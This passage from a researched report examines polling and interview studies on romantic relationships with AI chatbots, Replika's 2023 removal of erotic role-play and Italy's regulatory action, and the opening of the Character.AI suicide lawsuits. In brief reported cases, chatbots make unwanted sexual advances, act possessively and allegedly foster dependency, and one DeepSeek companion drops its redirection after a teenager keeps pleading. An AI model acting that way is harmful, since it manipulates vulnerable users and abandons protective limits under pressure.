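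The figures are lowest for flirting, which may be because some people object only when a partner becomes attached to the AI. In another commercial survey, by the AI companion website AI Girlfriend Coach (2026), 50.5 per cent of 1,709 American adults considered a partner's romantic or sexual relationship with an AI to be cheating, including 33.4 per cent who objected to any such interaction and 17.1 per cent who objected only once the partner became attached. A question about a love affair would capture both groups, while a question about a single conversation would miss most of the second.

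None of these surveys gives a trustworthy national figure. Two of them, however, unexpectedly found that young Americans are the most likely to call an AI romance cheating. In Talker Research's survey, 24 per cent of all respondents called it cheating, compared with 36 per cent of Generation Z. A SurveyMonkey poll by Vantage Point Counseling, a Texas firm, found the same pattern. iHeart's *Only Half Of Adults Consider An AI Romance Cheating* (2025) reports that 56 per cent of that poll's 18- to 29-year-olds say it is cheating, while half of the over-60s say it is not. Vantage Point's *Artificial Romance* lists the leniency of older adults among the study's key findings.

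This pattern holds even though young people use chatbots for romance far more. In Talker Research's survey, 27 per cent of Generation Z had had a flirtatious or romantic conversation with one, compared with 2 per cent of baby boomers. To call something cheating, a person has to believe there is a rival. A 70-year-old who thinks a chatbot is a toy may find a husband's affair with it ridiculous or repellent without considering it infidelity. A 22-year-old who knows people in love with chatbots has more reason to see one as a rival. The Helsinki library visitors, who were more lenient towards married clients of robots, may also not have seen the robots as rivals.

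On this reading, the cheating question partly measures how seriously people take AI relationships, and a generation can give a high figure because it sees such relationships as real. Young people are also more often in new relationships whose rules are still unsettled. The 27 per cent who flirt with chatbots and the 36 per cent who call it cheating may also be different people. Talker Research's write-up adds some confusion by saying both that the 36 per cent consider it cheating and that they consider it a "dealbreaker". Someone could leave a partner over a chatbot without thinking the partner had been unfaithful, perhaps because the habit was embarrassing or took up every evening.

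Poll answers about whether AI romance is cheating are also poor evidence of support for a law restricting it. Cheating concerns what partners owe each other, so the question doesn't apply to single people who talk to chatbots.

### Restricting it for minors

A large majority of American voters support keeping children away from romantic and sexual chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, paid Morning Consult to question 2,076 registered voters from 13 to 15 February 2025. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 82 per cent agreed that under-16s should be "prohibited from accessing AI chatbots designed to form romantic or erotic relationships". Sixty-eight per cent of all voters surveyed agreed strongly, and 11 per cent disagreed.

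The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov found an even higher figure later in 2025, when they surveyed 2,000 voting-age Americans. They asked whether tech firms should be "PROHIBITED from deploying AI chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors" (capitals in original). The institute's *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 96 per cent of Trump voters, 93 per cent of Harris voters and 92 per cent of adults under 35 agreed.

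Most of the gap between the two polls comes from how they handled undecided respondents. Morning Consult counted the 6 per cent with no opinion in its total, while the institute recorded only three such people among 2,000 and left them out. If Morning Consult's undecided voters are removed, its 82 per cent becomes 88. The remaining difference is small enough that wording could explain it, since "sexual conversations" is a narrower and more alarming phrase than "romantic or erotic relationships".

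Michael Toscano, who co-wrote both the institute's report and *Secret Soulmates*, calls the results "a mandate". That is fair for the results on sexual chatbots for children, but another of the institute's questions is much less convincing. Respondents had to choose whether Congress should give priority to stopping state laws that could burden technology companies or to guardrails protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety per cent chose the guardrails. The question included no drawbacks to the guardrails and left out the argument that a single national law might protect children better than fifty different ones.

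Parents gave similar answers in a survey for a campaign group, the National Parents Union. The group released its *NPU Poll* (2026) in March to support its case against a federal bill that it believed would weaken state protections for children. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,511 parents of public school pupils, and more than 79 per cent backed every AI guardrail they were asked about, with majorities in both parties. CIP's international results complicate this slightly, because parents in that survey were more likely than other adults to use AI companions (54.5 per cent against 42.2) and had less strict views about children's use of AI.

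Support for restrictions falls when a question names a measure that would also affect adults. Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of adults think children need protection from some online material, but only "more than half" support age verification for AI, including companions, compared with more than six in ten for social media and games. Respondents probably realised that age checks on AI would apply to them too, and many were worried about privacy and data security.

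Pew Research Center surveyed 9,750 adults in May and June 2026 and found that nearly six in ten favoured banning under-16s from social media. In Morning Consult's poll, support for keeping the same age group from romantic or erotic chatbots was more than 20 points higher. The samples and dates differ, but a gap that large suggests that people want to protect children from sex and romance more than from the general risks of being online. Worries about children also go beyond sex, since 87.4 per cent of CIP's respondents feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI.

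### Restricting it for adults

No good poll appears to have asked whether the law should restrict an adult's romance with an AI, which weakens any claim that the public demands such a law. The omission is strange because pollsters have asked so often about children and about cheating.

The closest American question is in the Morning Consult poll, which asked whether it was acceptable for technology companies to offer users "AI chatbots that form romantic or erotic relationships". Among all voters, 24 per cent agreed and 60 per cent disagreed, including 43 per cent who disagreed strongly. The group's press release, *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* (MacKenzie 2025), puts disagreement at 61 per cent because it adds two rounded numbers. People who want to ban a product will normally also think it unacceptable to sell, so 60 per cent is a rough upper limit on support for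 a ban in that sample. Actual support is probably well below that, since people think many legal products are unacceptable. Some respondents may also have been thinking of teenagers, because the question said "users" without mentioning age.

The pollsters did not ask why people objected. In the press release, an executive of the group attributes the concern to the risk of emotional dependence, but voters may have had other reasons. They were also asked how they felt about chatbots designed to form romantic relationships, with answers ranging from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned". Voters who were disgusted and voters who feared for lonely people would both have chosen "very concerned", and the scale had no answer for voters who liked the idea.

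Meta, which makes chatbots, sponsored an earlier exercise in which people were asked more directly what should be allowed. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing papers, argued in small groups and questioned experts. They rated the same proposals before and after these discussions. Three of the proposals concerned romance, directly or by implication, and the table gives the percentage in favour each time.

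| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to keep to "friendly companionship only" | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, "including romantic relationships" | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Let users, informed or not, interact as they wish "within legal bounds" | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

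Many people supported proposals that contradict each other. After the discussions, 78 per cent of Brazilians wanted chatbots to avoid romance, and 64 per cent wanted users to be free to interact with them in any lawful way. These figures total 142 per cent, so at least 42 per cent must have supported both. The proposal to allow any lawful interaction also won more support than the other proposal about users' freedom, which mentioned romance. It did so despite being more permissive, because it applied even to users who had not been told they were talking to a machine. People seem to favour freedom in general but hesitate when it involves romance.

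Comparing Meta's American results with the Morning Consult poll shows how much wording can matter. Before their discussions, 37 per cent of Meta's American participants favoured letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots and 47 per cent were opposed. That is a 10-point lead for opponents, compared with 36 points in the Morning Consult poll. A campaigner could cite the later Morning Consult poll to say that voters reject AI romance by five to two, while a company could cite Meta's earlier results to say that the country is divided.

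Excluding undecided respondents barely narrows the gap, leaving support at 41 per cent in Meta's exercise and 29 per cent in the Morning Consult poll. The difference more likely comes from whom the questions were about. Meta's participants judged what *users* should be able to do, provided they were informed, while Morning Consult's respondents judged what *companies* may offer, in a question that included the word "erotic". It is easier to object to a company that sells intimacy with AI than to an adult who wants it. Each sponsor used wording that suited it, intentionally or not.

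Other differences between the surveys could have contributed to the 13-point gap in support. They were conducted sixteen months apart, and in that time the family of the Florida teenager sued Character.AI. Morning Consult surveyed registered voters, whereas Meta's participants were adults willing to spend a weekend talking about AI. Only about one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed for the exercise took part. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed without testing both wordings on random halves of one sample, which would be cheap.

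Chang and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether argument changes minds. In Germany, support for allowing romance rose by more than 11 percentage points, but opposition stayed at about 50 per cent. The new supporters had previously been undecided or in the middle. Opposition fell by about five points in the United States and barely moved in Spain. One would expect these results if many opponents held the kind of fixed objection that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe. However, a single weekend is a weak test, and opponents may have found the other side's arguments unconvincing.

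The same exercise shows large divisions by sex and age. American men were about 20 points more favourable than women to letting users have romantic relationships with chatbots. Before the discussions, Americans under 45 were some 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to this and related freedoms. In Spain, however, support fell after the discussions among people aged 18 to 24 and rose among those aged 25 and over. The Spanish group included only about 35 people under 25, so a few changes of mind could have produced the shift. Even so, it is another reason to doubt that acceptance will simply rise as younger generations replace older ones.

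Much less is known about party and religion. The agreement between Trump and Harris voters concerns children and does not show that they would agree about adults. On that question, conservatives might be torn between attachment to marriage and dislike of regulation, and liberals between sexual tolerance and distrust of technology companies. Religious teaching on sex and marriage could also lead people to object to AI romance, but neither Americans for Responsible Innovation nor Chang and colleagues include religion among the characteristics they report.

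## How people in AI relationships experience stigma

Most people who judge AI romance in polls and experiments have never tried it, but those who have usually know what others think of it. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in spring and summer 2026. Twelve participants also annotated screenshots of important moments in their chats. A 24-year-old man from rural Brazil, whose partner was a ChatGPT persona, said the worst part was having to keep it secret: "If you tell someone, they will say that you are crazy."

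One interviewee expected people to judge him rather than the chatbot, so he hid the relationship. Other interviews and online forum posts suggest a longer sequence in which people come across mockery of AI relationships, begin to doubt themselves, hide the relationship from family and friends, and look for acceptance among strangers online. Few accounts include every step, and some people skip the first or never reach the last.

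### From mockery to self-doubt

Mockery can affect people who have told nobody about their relationship. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 21-year-old woman who used Character.AI, watched videos making fun of people who turn to AI for emotional support. She read comments saying they do it "because no one loves them", felt ashamed, and began to question whether what she was doing was okay. She applied a general insult to herself, which is how self-stigma works.

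Some people doubt themselves without mentioning any mockery. *The fragility of AI companionship* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 users, with an average age of 26, most of them in romantic relationships with a chatbot. They were recruited on Chinese social media but lived in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia. The study describes "normative uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a relationship is legitimate and what its rules are, when society has no settled customs for it. One man wondered why he was chatting with GPT "when I clearly have friends", and described a feeling of "self-deprecation". He seems to have absorbed the stereotype that only friendless people talk to chatbots, and to have thought less of himself for doing it.

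Not all shame comes from stigma. A 21-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker that she felt "a lot of guilt" because she couldn't separate herself from her companion, which she called an addiction. An 18-year-old man regretted having needed an AI partner to cope with exams. People can feel this way about any habit they can't control, whether or not others disapprove. Greater public tolerance would not help people who are unable to stop when they want to, though it might help the woman who watched the mocking videos.

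### What people hide, and from whom

Pang and colleagues recorded more than 62 hours of interviews with their 30 participants. They found that users hid their relationships from friends and family to avoid being called "delusional", and described this as "closeted intimacy". Several participants were relieved not to have to defend their attachments to the interviewers, and shared sexual and romantic details that they would have kept from more sceptical researchers.

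A person can face disapproval from one group and encouragement from another. A 20-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study had boyfriends on the companion app Kindroid, and lied about it to friends who were artists and strongly opposed to AI. "I hate living a lie," he said. His friends seem to have objected to AI in general, which fits the earlier finding that people who moralise one use of AI tend to moralise others. His family, by contrast, told him to use his Kindroid when he had an autistic meltdown, and he said that about 20 minutes of it calmed him down.

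Members of the Reddit forum analysed by Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe similarly mixed reactions when they tell others about their AI relationships. One member told the people closest to them and wrote, "Instead of support, I felt judgment." Another told their two children, and the older one stared while the younger asked to join in. A third said their husband welcomed the AI relationship because he saw his spouse changing for the better.

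In about 4.1 per cent of the posts, the writer's human partner knew about the AI, and in only 0.7 per cent the writer was keeping it secret from a partner. These figures don't show that openness is more common than secrecy, because in 72.1 per cent of the posts the writer was single or did not mention a partner, and someone deceiving a spouse has good reason not to mention them. The percentages are also rough, since a second language model that classified the same posts agreed only moderately with the first.

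People may also keep a relationship private without being ashamed of it. For *The Real Her?*, Zhang and Li (2025) held half-hour interviews in July and August 2024 with 14 women in China who had romantic or intimate relationships with AI. The women rarely discussed these relationships in online communities, and one said that doing so felt "too personal". Many people would say the same about a human partner. The Brazilian man had another reason for confiding in a chatbot, which was that his former girlfriend had repeated something he told her and it had spread among his friends. So secrecy can be part of an AI partner's appeal, as well as a burden that stigma imposes.

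### Finding acceptance online

The Reddit forum had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied it, and some members had discovered it through hostile posts elsewhere on the site. Members sought validation of their relationships in 28.5 per cent of the posts and offered support to others in 18.6 per cent. One wanted to be told, "I'm not a bad person just for falling in love with her." The moderators protect the supportive atmosphere by admitting only adults and banning discussion of whether AI is conscious, which tends to derail conversations about relationships.

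Even in this friendly setting, members defend themselves against stereotypes. "I'm not lonely," one wrote, before listing a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job. New members often stress that they did not seek an AI partner. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret such stories as a way for members to present themselves as rational people who happened to find love. Because people who expect to be called desperate have a reason to say that the relationship just happened, there is some doubt about the finding that more relationships in the forum began by accident than on purpose.

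A community that shields people from contempt may also shield them from useful criticism. One member admitted that they might be "seeking the echo chamber", and only 1.9 per cent of posts contained warnings about risks. Pang and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern among Chinese users. One married woman contacted others who had become too absorbed in their AI partners and helped them manage their emotions. Another participant posted songs and mock advertisements she had made with her AI, and the response led her to reconnect with old friends.

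### The study that found no stigma

Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, found no evidence of stigma in 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments from Xiaohongshu (rednote), a Chinese social media platform, or in interviews with 23 people, 12 of whom had experienced AI romance. Users of the platform who had AI partners shared their relationships openly and enthusiastically. The best known of them, an influencer called Lisa, attracted more than 933,000 followers after describing how she fell in love with a ChatGPT persona. She introduced it to her mother, who praised it for looking after her daughter. In a poll on the platform, 62 per cent of 10,555 people said dating an AI was not cheating.

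Neither country nor platform can explain why one study found stigma and the other did not, because Pang and colleagues also recruited mainly on rednote, and they found concealment. The two studies share three authors and apparently some participants, since both quote a married woman with an AI partner called Warm. China may be more accepting of AI relationships because romance games for women and virtual pop idols have made love for fictional characters familiar in East Asia. Some of Pang and colleagues' participants described their AI partners as an extension of that tradition.

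The more likely explanation is that the studies looked at different audiences. A woman can write about her AI boyfriend to strangers under a pseudonym and never mention him to her parents. Wang and colleagues focused on what people shared online and how their relationships developed, while the later interviewers asked directly about stigma and life offline.

The 2025 study also contains signs of hostility. One woman who had built her own AI partner said it had created its own social media accounts, and she described managing "the trolls" who attacked it in the comments. A computer analysis of comments on opinion posts gave an average score of 0.49, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), but the scores varied widely, so the near-neutral average could conceal many hostile comments balanced by as many friendly ones. The study shows that some users felt free to talk about AI romance on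 one platform, but not that stigma was absent.

All these studies probably miss the people who are most ashamed. Pang and colleagues required participants to have made at least ten posts or comments on rednote about their AI partner. The team contacted more than 200 bloggers to find 30 suitable participants, and two people withdrew on learning that the interviews would be recorded. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly in online communities and partly by approaching people who had already gone public. Recruiting this way makes concealment look rarer and online support look more common than they are. The women Zhang and Li interviewed mostly stayed out of such communities and may be closer to the typical user in that respect.

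Pataranutaporn and colleagues say they want to "destigmatize" AI companionship, and two researchers on Pang's team had experimented with AI intimacy themselves. This sympathy probably helped participants speak freely, but it may also have made the researchers more willing to accept participants' accounts of how critics behave.

### Whether stigma itself does harm

Members of the Reddit forum argue that mockery makes vulnerable people worse off. "Isolated people are not going to magically become less isolated if you bully them," one wrote, adding that harassment was driving people out of such groups. Hiding the relationship could also isolate people. Another member could not tell colleagues, friends or family about the partner they felt closest to, and said that this "makes me feel distant from my own life at times".

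But many people were isolated before they experienced any stigma. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants had unsupportive families, and many had turned to AI because they were lonely. One of the women in China said she began spending more time with AI after a conflict with her friends, who then "struggled to understand why I chose AI over their company". Her withdrawal may have caused their disapproval, or the disapproval may have made her withdraw further.

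A few cases suggest that shame does little to keep people away from a chatbot if they have nobody else to turn to, although some people might defend disapproval as a way to get users to leave a bad relationship. The man with boyfriends on Kindroid stopped for a while because he was ashamed, but he felt lonely and went back. In the same study, seven of the 16 participants had broken up with an AI companion, and five of the seven later returned. By contrast, a 20-year-old woman deleted her app after about two months, when she was spending more time with friends and no longer needed the distraction.

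The evidence that stigma deters people from seeking help is weaker still. One forum member, who relied on a companion to prevent suicide and self-harm, wrote that people they had previously confided in had abandoned them. That could discourage them from confiding in people again, but they had disclosed distress, not an AI relationship. One of Pang and colleagues' participants discussed her AI use with a therapist, who had first suggested it and later advised her not to rely on it too much. The Brazilian man gave up medication and therapy, but his reason was that he thought his anxiety had improved. Still, people who would hide an AI partner from a sceptical researcher might also hide it from a sceptical doctor, who would then not know about an important part of their lives.

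Interviews are good evidence that some users feel ashamed and hide things as a result. Interviews can't show how common this is, or how the same people would have fared if others had been kinder. To find out, researchers would need to follow users over time, record whom they told and how those people reacted, and compare them with similar users who met less hostility. Even then, users already in more distress might provoke worse reactions, which would make the stigma look more harmful than it was.

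### GPT-4o and users' influence on the rules

Many users' companions ran on GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that they found warmer than its successor. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5, soon restored it for paying customers, and retired it in 2026. The Reddit posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected end in August 2025, so they cover only the reaction to the first withdrawal. One user who lost access for a week wrote that "it felt like my heart was ripped from my chest". Another signed up for a 13-hour work shift to pay for a subscription that would bring the companion back. Others saved old conversations and wrote instructions for recreating a familiar personality on the new model. Replika's users had grieved similarly in 2023.

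The protest made these relationships more visible, and some people responded with contempt. One newcomer found the Reddit forum through what they called "a hateful post" in a general ChatGPT forum during the changeover, and was "SO shocked (and relieved)" to discover others like themselves. A few hostile posts don't show what the wider public thought. The size of the protest is uncertain too. Pang and colleagues write that "millions" called for GPT-4o's return, but only in passing and citing another source.

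GPT-4o's temporary return suggests that users can influence a company when they are also its customers. Their influence was limited even before OpenAI retired the model for good. After GPT-4o came back, one user complained that ChatGPT had become much stricter and would hardly "go any further than a kiss".

Users seem to have had much less influence on legislation. About 11 per cent of the Reddit posts argued for wider acceptance of AI relationships, but the forum prohibits political discussion, so members can't easily organise there to influence a bill. Someone who has not told their family about an AI partner is also unlikely to testify about it in public. Academics have partly spoken for users. Pataranutaporn and colleagues referred to a bill on companion chatbots then before California's legislature, and urged lawmakers to target specific conduct, such as deliberately creating dependency,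 and avoid blanket restrictions. This was their interpretation of users' posts, and users themselves might have asked for something else.

Users interviewed about rules have expressed a range of views, not just opposition. One woman in Zhang and Li's study wanted policies that would help people balance AI and human relationships, but feared that "too much interference" would make conversations feel unnatural. Another thought there should be limits on how intimate AI relationships can become, and a third wanted to stop companies from training new models on users' data without consent. In Chen and Hiniker's study, the woman who had watched the mocking videos wanted companies to filter what companions say, because hers had turned out to be possessive. A participant who used to shut her phone in a drawer so she could study would have liked help limiting her use.

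Users objected most to safeguards when their AI partner delivered them itself. An 18-year-old woman told her companion on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek that she loved it, and for several days it gently told her to love someone in the real world. She felt rejected by the one she loved and kept pleading until the chatbot agreed to be her partner.

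## Replika and the Italian regulator

In February 2023, chatbots on the companion app Replika stopped responding to adult users' sexual messages and changed the subject. In the same week, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the app to stop handling Italian users' data. The documents show a looser connection between the order and the chatbots' change than many accounts do, which treat the order as the cause.

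### How Replika sold romance

In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the San Francisco company Luka, made a chatbot from the messages of a friend who had died, and she launched Replika about a year later (PC Gamer, *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*). According to TheGamer, Kuyda said the company noticed romantic use only in 2018 and at first wanted to stop it. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports that Luka later charged $69.99 a year to let users make the chatbot a romantic partner. Luka claimed two million users at the time, 250,000 of them paying.

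In late 2022 PC Gamer's reporter saw advertisements for Replika that promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". A company representative said that a single ad focused on romance had run for less than two weeks, which PC Gamer thought played down the campaign. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company emphasised sexual content once it realised this could raise subscriptions. Kuyda denied luring users with promises of sex, though she confirmed that the company had briefly experimented with "hot selfies" and advertised them. Rodichev had left to run another chatbot company and may have had a motive to criticise Replika, but the ads fit his account better than hers.

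Some customers wanted Replika to be less sexual. In January 2023 Vice reported that the chatbot was making sexual advances to people who had not invited them, and one reviewer wrote, "My AI sexually harassed me." These users had chosen an AI companion, so they were unlikely to object to AI companions in general.

### The order of February 2023

The authority, the Garante privacy, acted on 2 February 2023 after journalists tested the app. It gave its reasons in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who said they were underage, and the chatbot gave children "utterly inappropriate replies" for their stage of development.

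The authority's other main objection concerned the lawful basis for Replika's use of personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may process personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent or a contract. Replika's privacy policy disclosed so little that the authority could not tell which ground the company relied on. The company could not rely on a contract with children, because minors in Italy cannot validly agree to one for a service that takes so much of their data.

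The authority therefore ordered Luka to stop processing the data of everyone in Italy, with immediate effect. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order closed the app there to adults as well as children. The authority said the order was this broad because the app had no age check and because of the other infringements. Luka also had 20 days to report what it had done. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the 20 days as a period for complying, but the block itself allowed no delay.

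The authority did not condemn sexual content for adults or tell Luka to remove erotic role-play. Two of its concerns were not limited to children. It noted complaints about sexually inappropriate content in app-store reviews, without giving the reviewers' ages, and it referred repeatedly to "emotionally vulnerable individuals", who may be adults. It worried that Replika, which promised to improve users' moods, could increase the risks to these people by acting on their moods. This concern is based on harm and applies equally to chatbot friends and chatbot lovers.

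### Why the company removed the feature

The order covered only Italy, but Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* reports that the administrator of a Facebook group passed on the company's confirmation a week later. *Replika your money or your wife* (2023), a critical blog essay, reproduces a post of 12 February in which Kuyda wrote that the filters "are here to stay" and were necessary for safety. Five days later she told Vice that with unfiltered models "it's just hard to make that experience safe for everyone".

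In March Kuyda went further and told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or pressure from investors. She said she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards, and wanted to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". The blog essay partly supports her, since it dates the first filtering to January, before the order. But the company could have started filtering in January as a limited response to the complaints about unwanted advances, then extended it because of the order.

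Luka's letters to the authority are hard to reconcile with her public denial that the change was related to Italy. On 31 March 2023, less than two weeks after Tong's article appeared, the company asked the authority to lift the block and listed what it had done. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises that letter. Among the steps that Luka described "with specific reference to the Garante's decision" was restricting sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February. Luka was therefore offering a version of that change as a reason to lift the block.

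The letter shows that Luka expected the authority to welcome limits on sexual content, even for adults. It does not prove that the order caused the removal, because a company that wants a regulator to lift a ban will mention any helpful change it has made, whatever the reason for it.

Investors may also have influenced the change, though the evidence is circumstantial. Andrew Artz, an investor, told Tong that many leading venture capital firms avoid "vice" industries to protect their reputations. Two of Replika's board members came from venture capital firms, and neither answered Tong's questions. If investors did press for the change, other people's disgust could have affected the product even if no investor shared it.

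Kuyda does not seem to have found AI romance shameful. In July 2023 she predicted that the stigma of dating a chatbot would soon disappear (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). Her "ethical standards" may have included some distaste for explicit sex, but she did not specify them.

### The revolt and the partial reversal

Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, with his wife's permission. After the update he called the chatbot "a shell of her former self". Others used the word "lobotomized", demanded refunds or left one-star reviews, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

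For some adults, sex was part of what made Replika helpful. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* describes two women with histories of abuse who said that sex with their Replikas was the best they had ever had. The filters also affected people who had not wanted sex. Users told The Decoder and other outlets that the filters interrupted ordinary affection, and one parent said their non-verbal autistic daughter "misses her friend".

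Stigma made the loss harder to bear. "How do I tell anyone around me about how I'm grieving?" Butterworth asked. He eventually found comfort in texting a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot.

On 24 March Luka partly reversed the change by letting anyone who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version, including its erotic role-play. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* quotes Kuyda telling users that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful".

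The cut-off date is hard to explain as child protection. The authority found that people who joined before February had faced no age check, while Luka said that new users now had to enter a date of birth showing they were 18. The company thus restored sexual content for the users whose ages it had checked least and withheld it from adults who joined later. Luka could answer that adult content had always been behind a paywall, which would have kept out many children. Even so, the date makes more sense as a way to placate existing customers, who were the ones grieving and asking for refunds.

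### What researchers measured

De Freitas and colleagues used language models to classify the tone of 12,793 posts that 3,784 users made on Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, partly because users were joking bitterly or sharing ways round the filters. The negative share of all posts rose from roughly 25 to 38 per cent. No such shift occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

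Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", increased from 4 to 63. The total number of posts also rose, but at the earlier rate only about 13 would have contained such phrases. Even after the increase, they appeared in fewer than one post in 150. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, so anger about money was much more common than this kind of distress, at least in public.

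The classification was also imperfect. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 40, the writer connected the sadness to the total loss of the companion. People who were upset had more reason to post. The Reddit data also cannot separate reactions to the loss of sex from reactions to the loss of a familiar personality.

De Freitas and colleagues used imagined updates to test cause and effect. In one experiment, 320 users of various companion apps read that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. In another experiment, 302 users imagined improvements instead. Participants rated how much they would mourn the original companion.

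| Imagined update | Average mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 |
| Companion becomes cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| No change | 14 |
| Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Companion can love hundreds of users at once | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the pattern to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. Participants who felt this more strongly also expected to mourn more, and offering the old version reduced both. On this account, removing erotic role-play hurt users because their partner seemed to have become someone else, and any change that felt like rejection could have the same effect. Most participants in the first experiment regarded their companion as a friend.

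These answers were about a hypothetical update, and coldness is not the same as refusing sex. However, another experiment found that users considered the loss of erotic role-play more disruptive to identity than the loss of facial expressions. The option to go back reduced the sense of loss but did not remove it, which suggests that Luka's restoration would not have repaired all the damage.

Butterworth's remark about Lily Rose complicates the theory. He said it broke his heart that "she knows it", as if the old companion were still present and aware of what had happened. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that users often separate the companion from the technology that runs it, which lets them think of it as intact but held back by the company. Such users would be angry at Luka on their companion's behalf, but might not feel that they had lost it.

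People formed strong attachments to an early system far less capable than the chatbots of 2026. When PC Gamer's reporter tried the filtered Replika in 2023, it sounded like a relentlessly cheerful customer service agent. A similar removal now might, if anything, cause a larger reaction, but companies also have more experience of these protests. According to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), Kuyda said in August 2025 that Replika still ran a model from 2020 for users who refused to move to a newer one.

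### The fine and what followed

In June 2023 Luka offered the authority an Italian version of Replika with a free tier and a paid tier that allowed romance but not sex. Eight days later the authority agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. Luka had to update its privacy policy, ask for users' ages, stop rejected children from entering a new date of birth, and make it easy for people to exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. None of the conditions barred sexual conversation between an adult and the chatbot, though officials may have asked for such a limit at a hearing on 31 May, before Luka made its offer.

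The authority finished its investigation in April 2025. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a lawful basis for each use of data, had given users inadequate information (and only in English), and had no working age checks. It listed sexually explicit content among the risks to minors. Because Luka said it served only adults, the authority reasoned that any data it collected from children was more than the service needed. It dropped a further charge about children's consent because Luka had not meant to offer children the service. It also found the newer age checks easy to get round.

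The authority announced the €5 million fine in Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), along with a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka appealed, and no ruling appears to have been published. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled a €15 million fine that the same authority had imposed on OpenAI. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) attributes that result to a procedural point with consequences for cross-border cases. Luka had also raised a cross-border objection, claiming a Dutch office that would have put the Dutch regulator in charge, but the Italian authority found no evidence that the office existed, so the OpenAI ruling does not settle Luka's appeal.

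*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that Replika uses misleading claims and manipulative design to draw users into psychological dependency. Dependence and deception can harm adults as well as children, and the complaint would apply even if Replika had no sexual content.

The Italian decisions show little sign of moral disgust. The authority had evidence of a specific danger to children and acted under a law that would have applied in the same way to a gambling app with no age check. Adults lost out because nobody could tell them apart from children. In Italy they lost the whole app from February until at least late June 2023, and the company then proposed to bring it back without sex, although the authority's conditions had not required that. Elsewhere, the order probably contributed to the removal of erotic role-play, but Kuyda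 denies it and the January filtering leaves room for doubt. For a company that cannot check ages, dropping a feature for everyone is cheaper than proving who is an adult, and a regulator concerned only with children has little reason to object.

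## Character.AI and Meta: deaths, leaked rules and new limits for teenagers

Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika without evidence that the app had injured any particular child. In the United States, two families filed lawsuits over the deaths of children who had held long conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, celebrities or characters the users invent. The lawsuits gave regulators named victims and a claim that a chatbot had contributed to the deaths.

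### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, describes her allegations in detail. The judge had to treat her factual allegations as true at that stage, so the order does not establish that they are.

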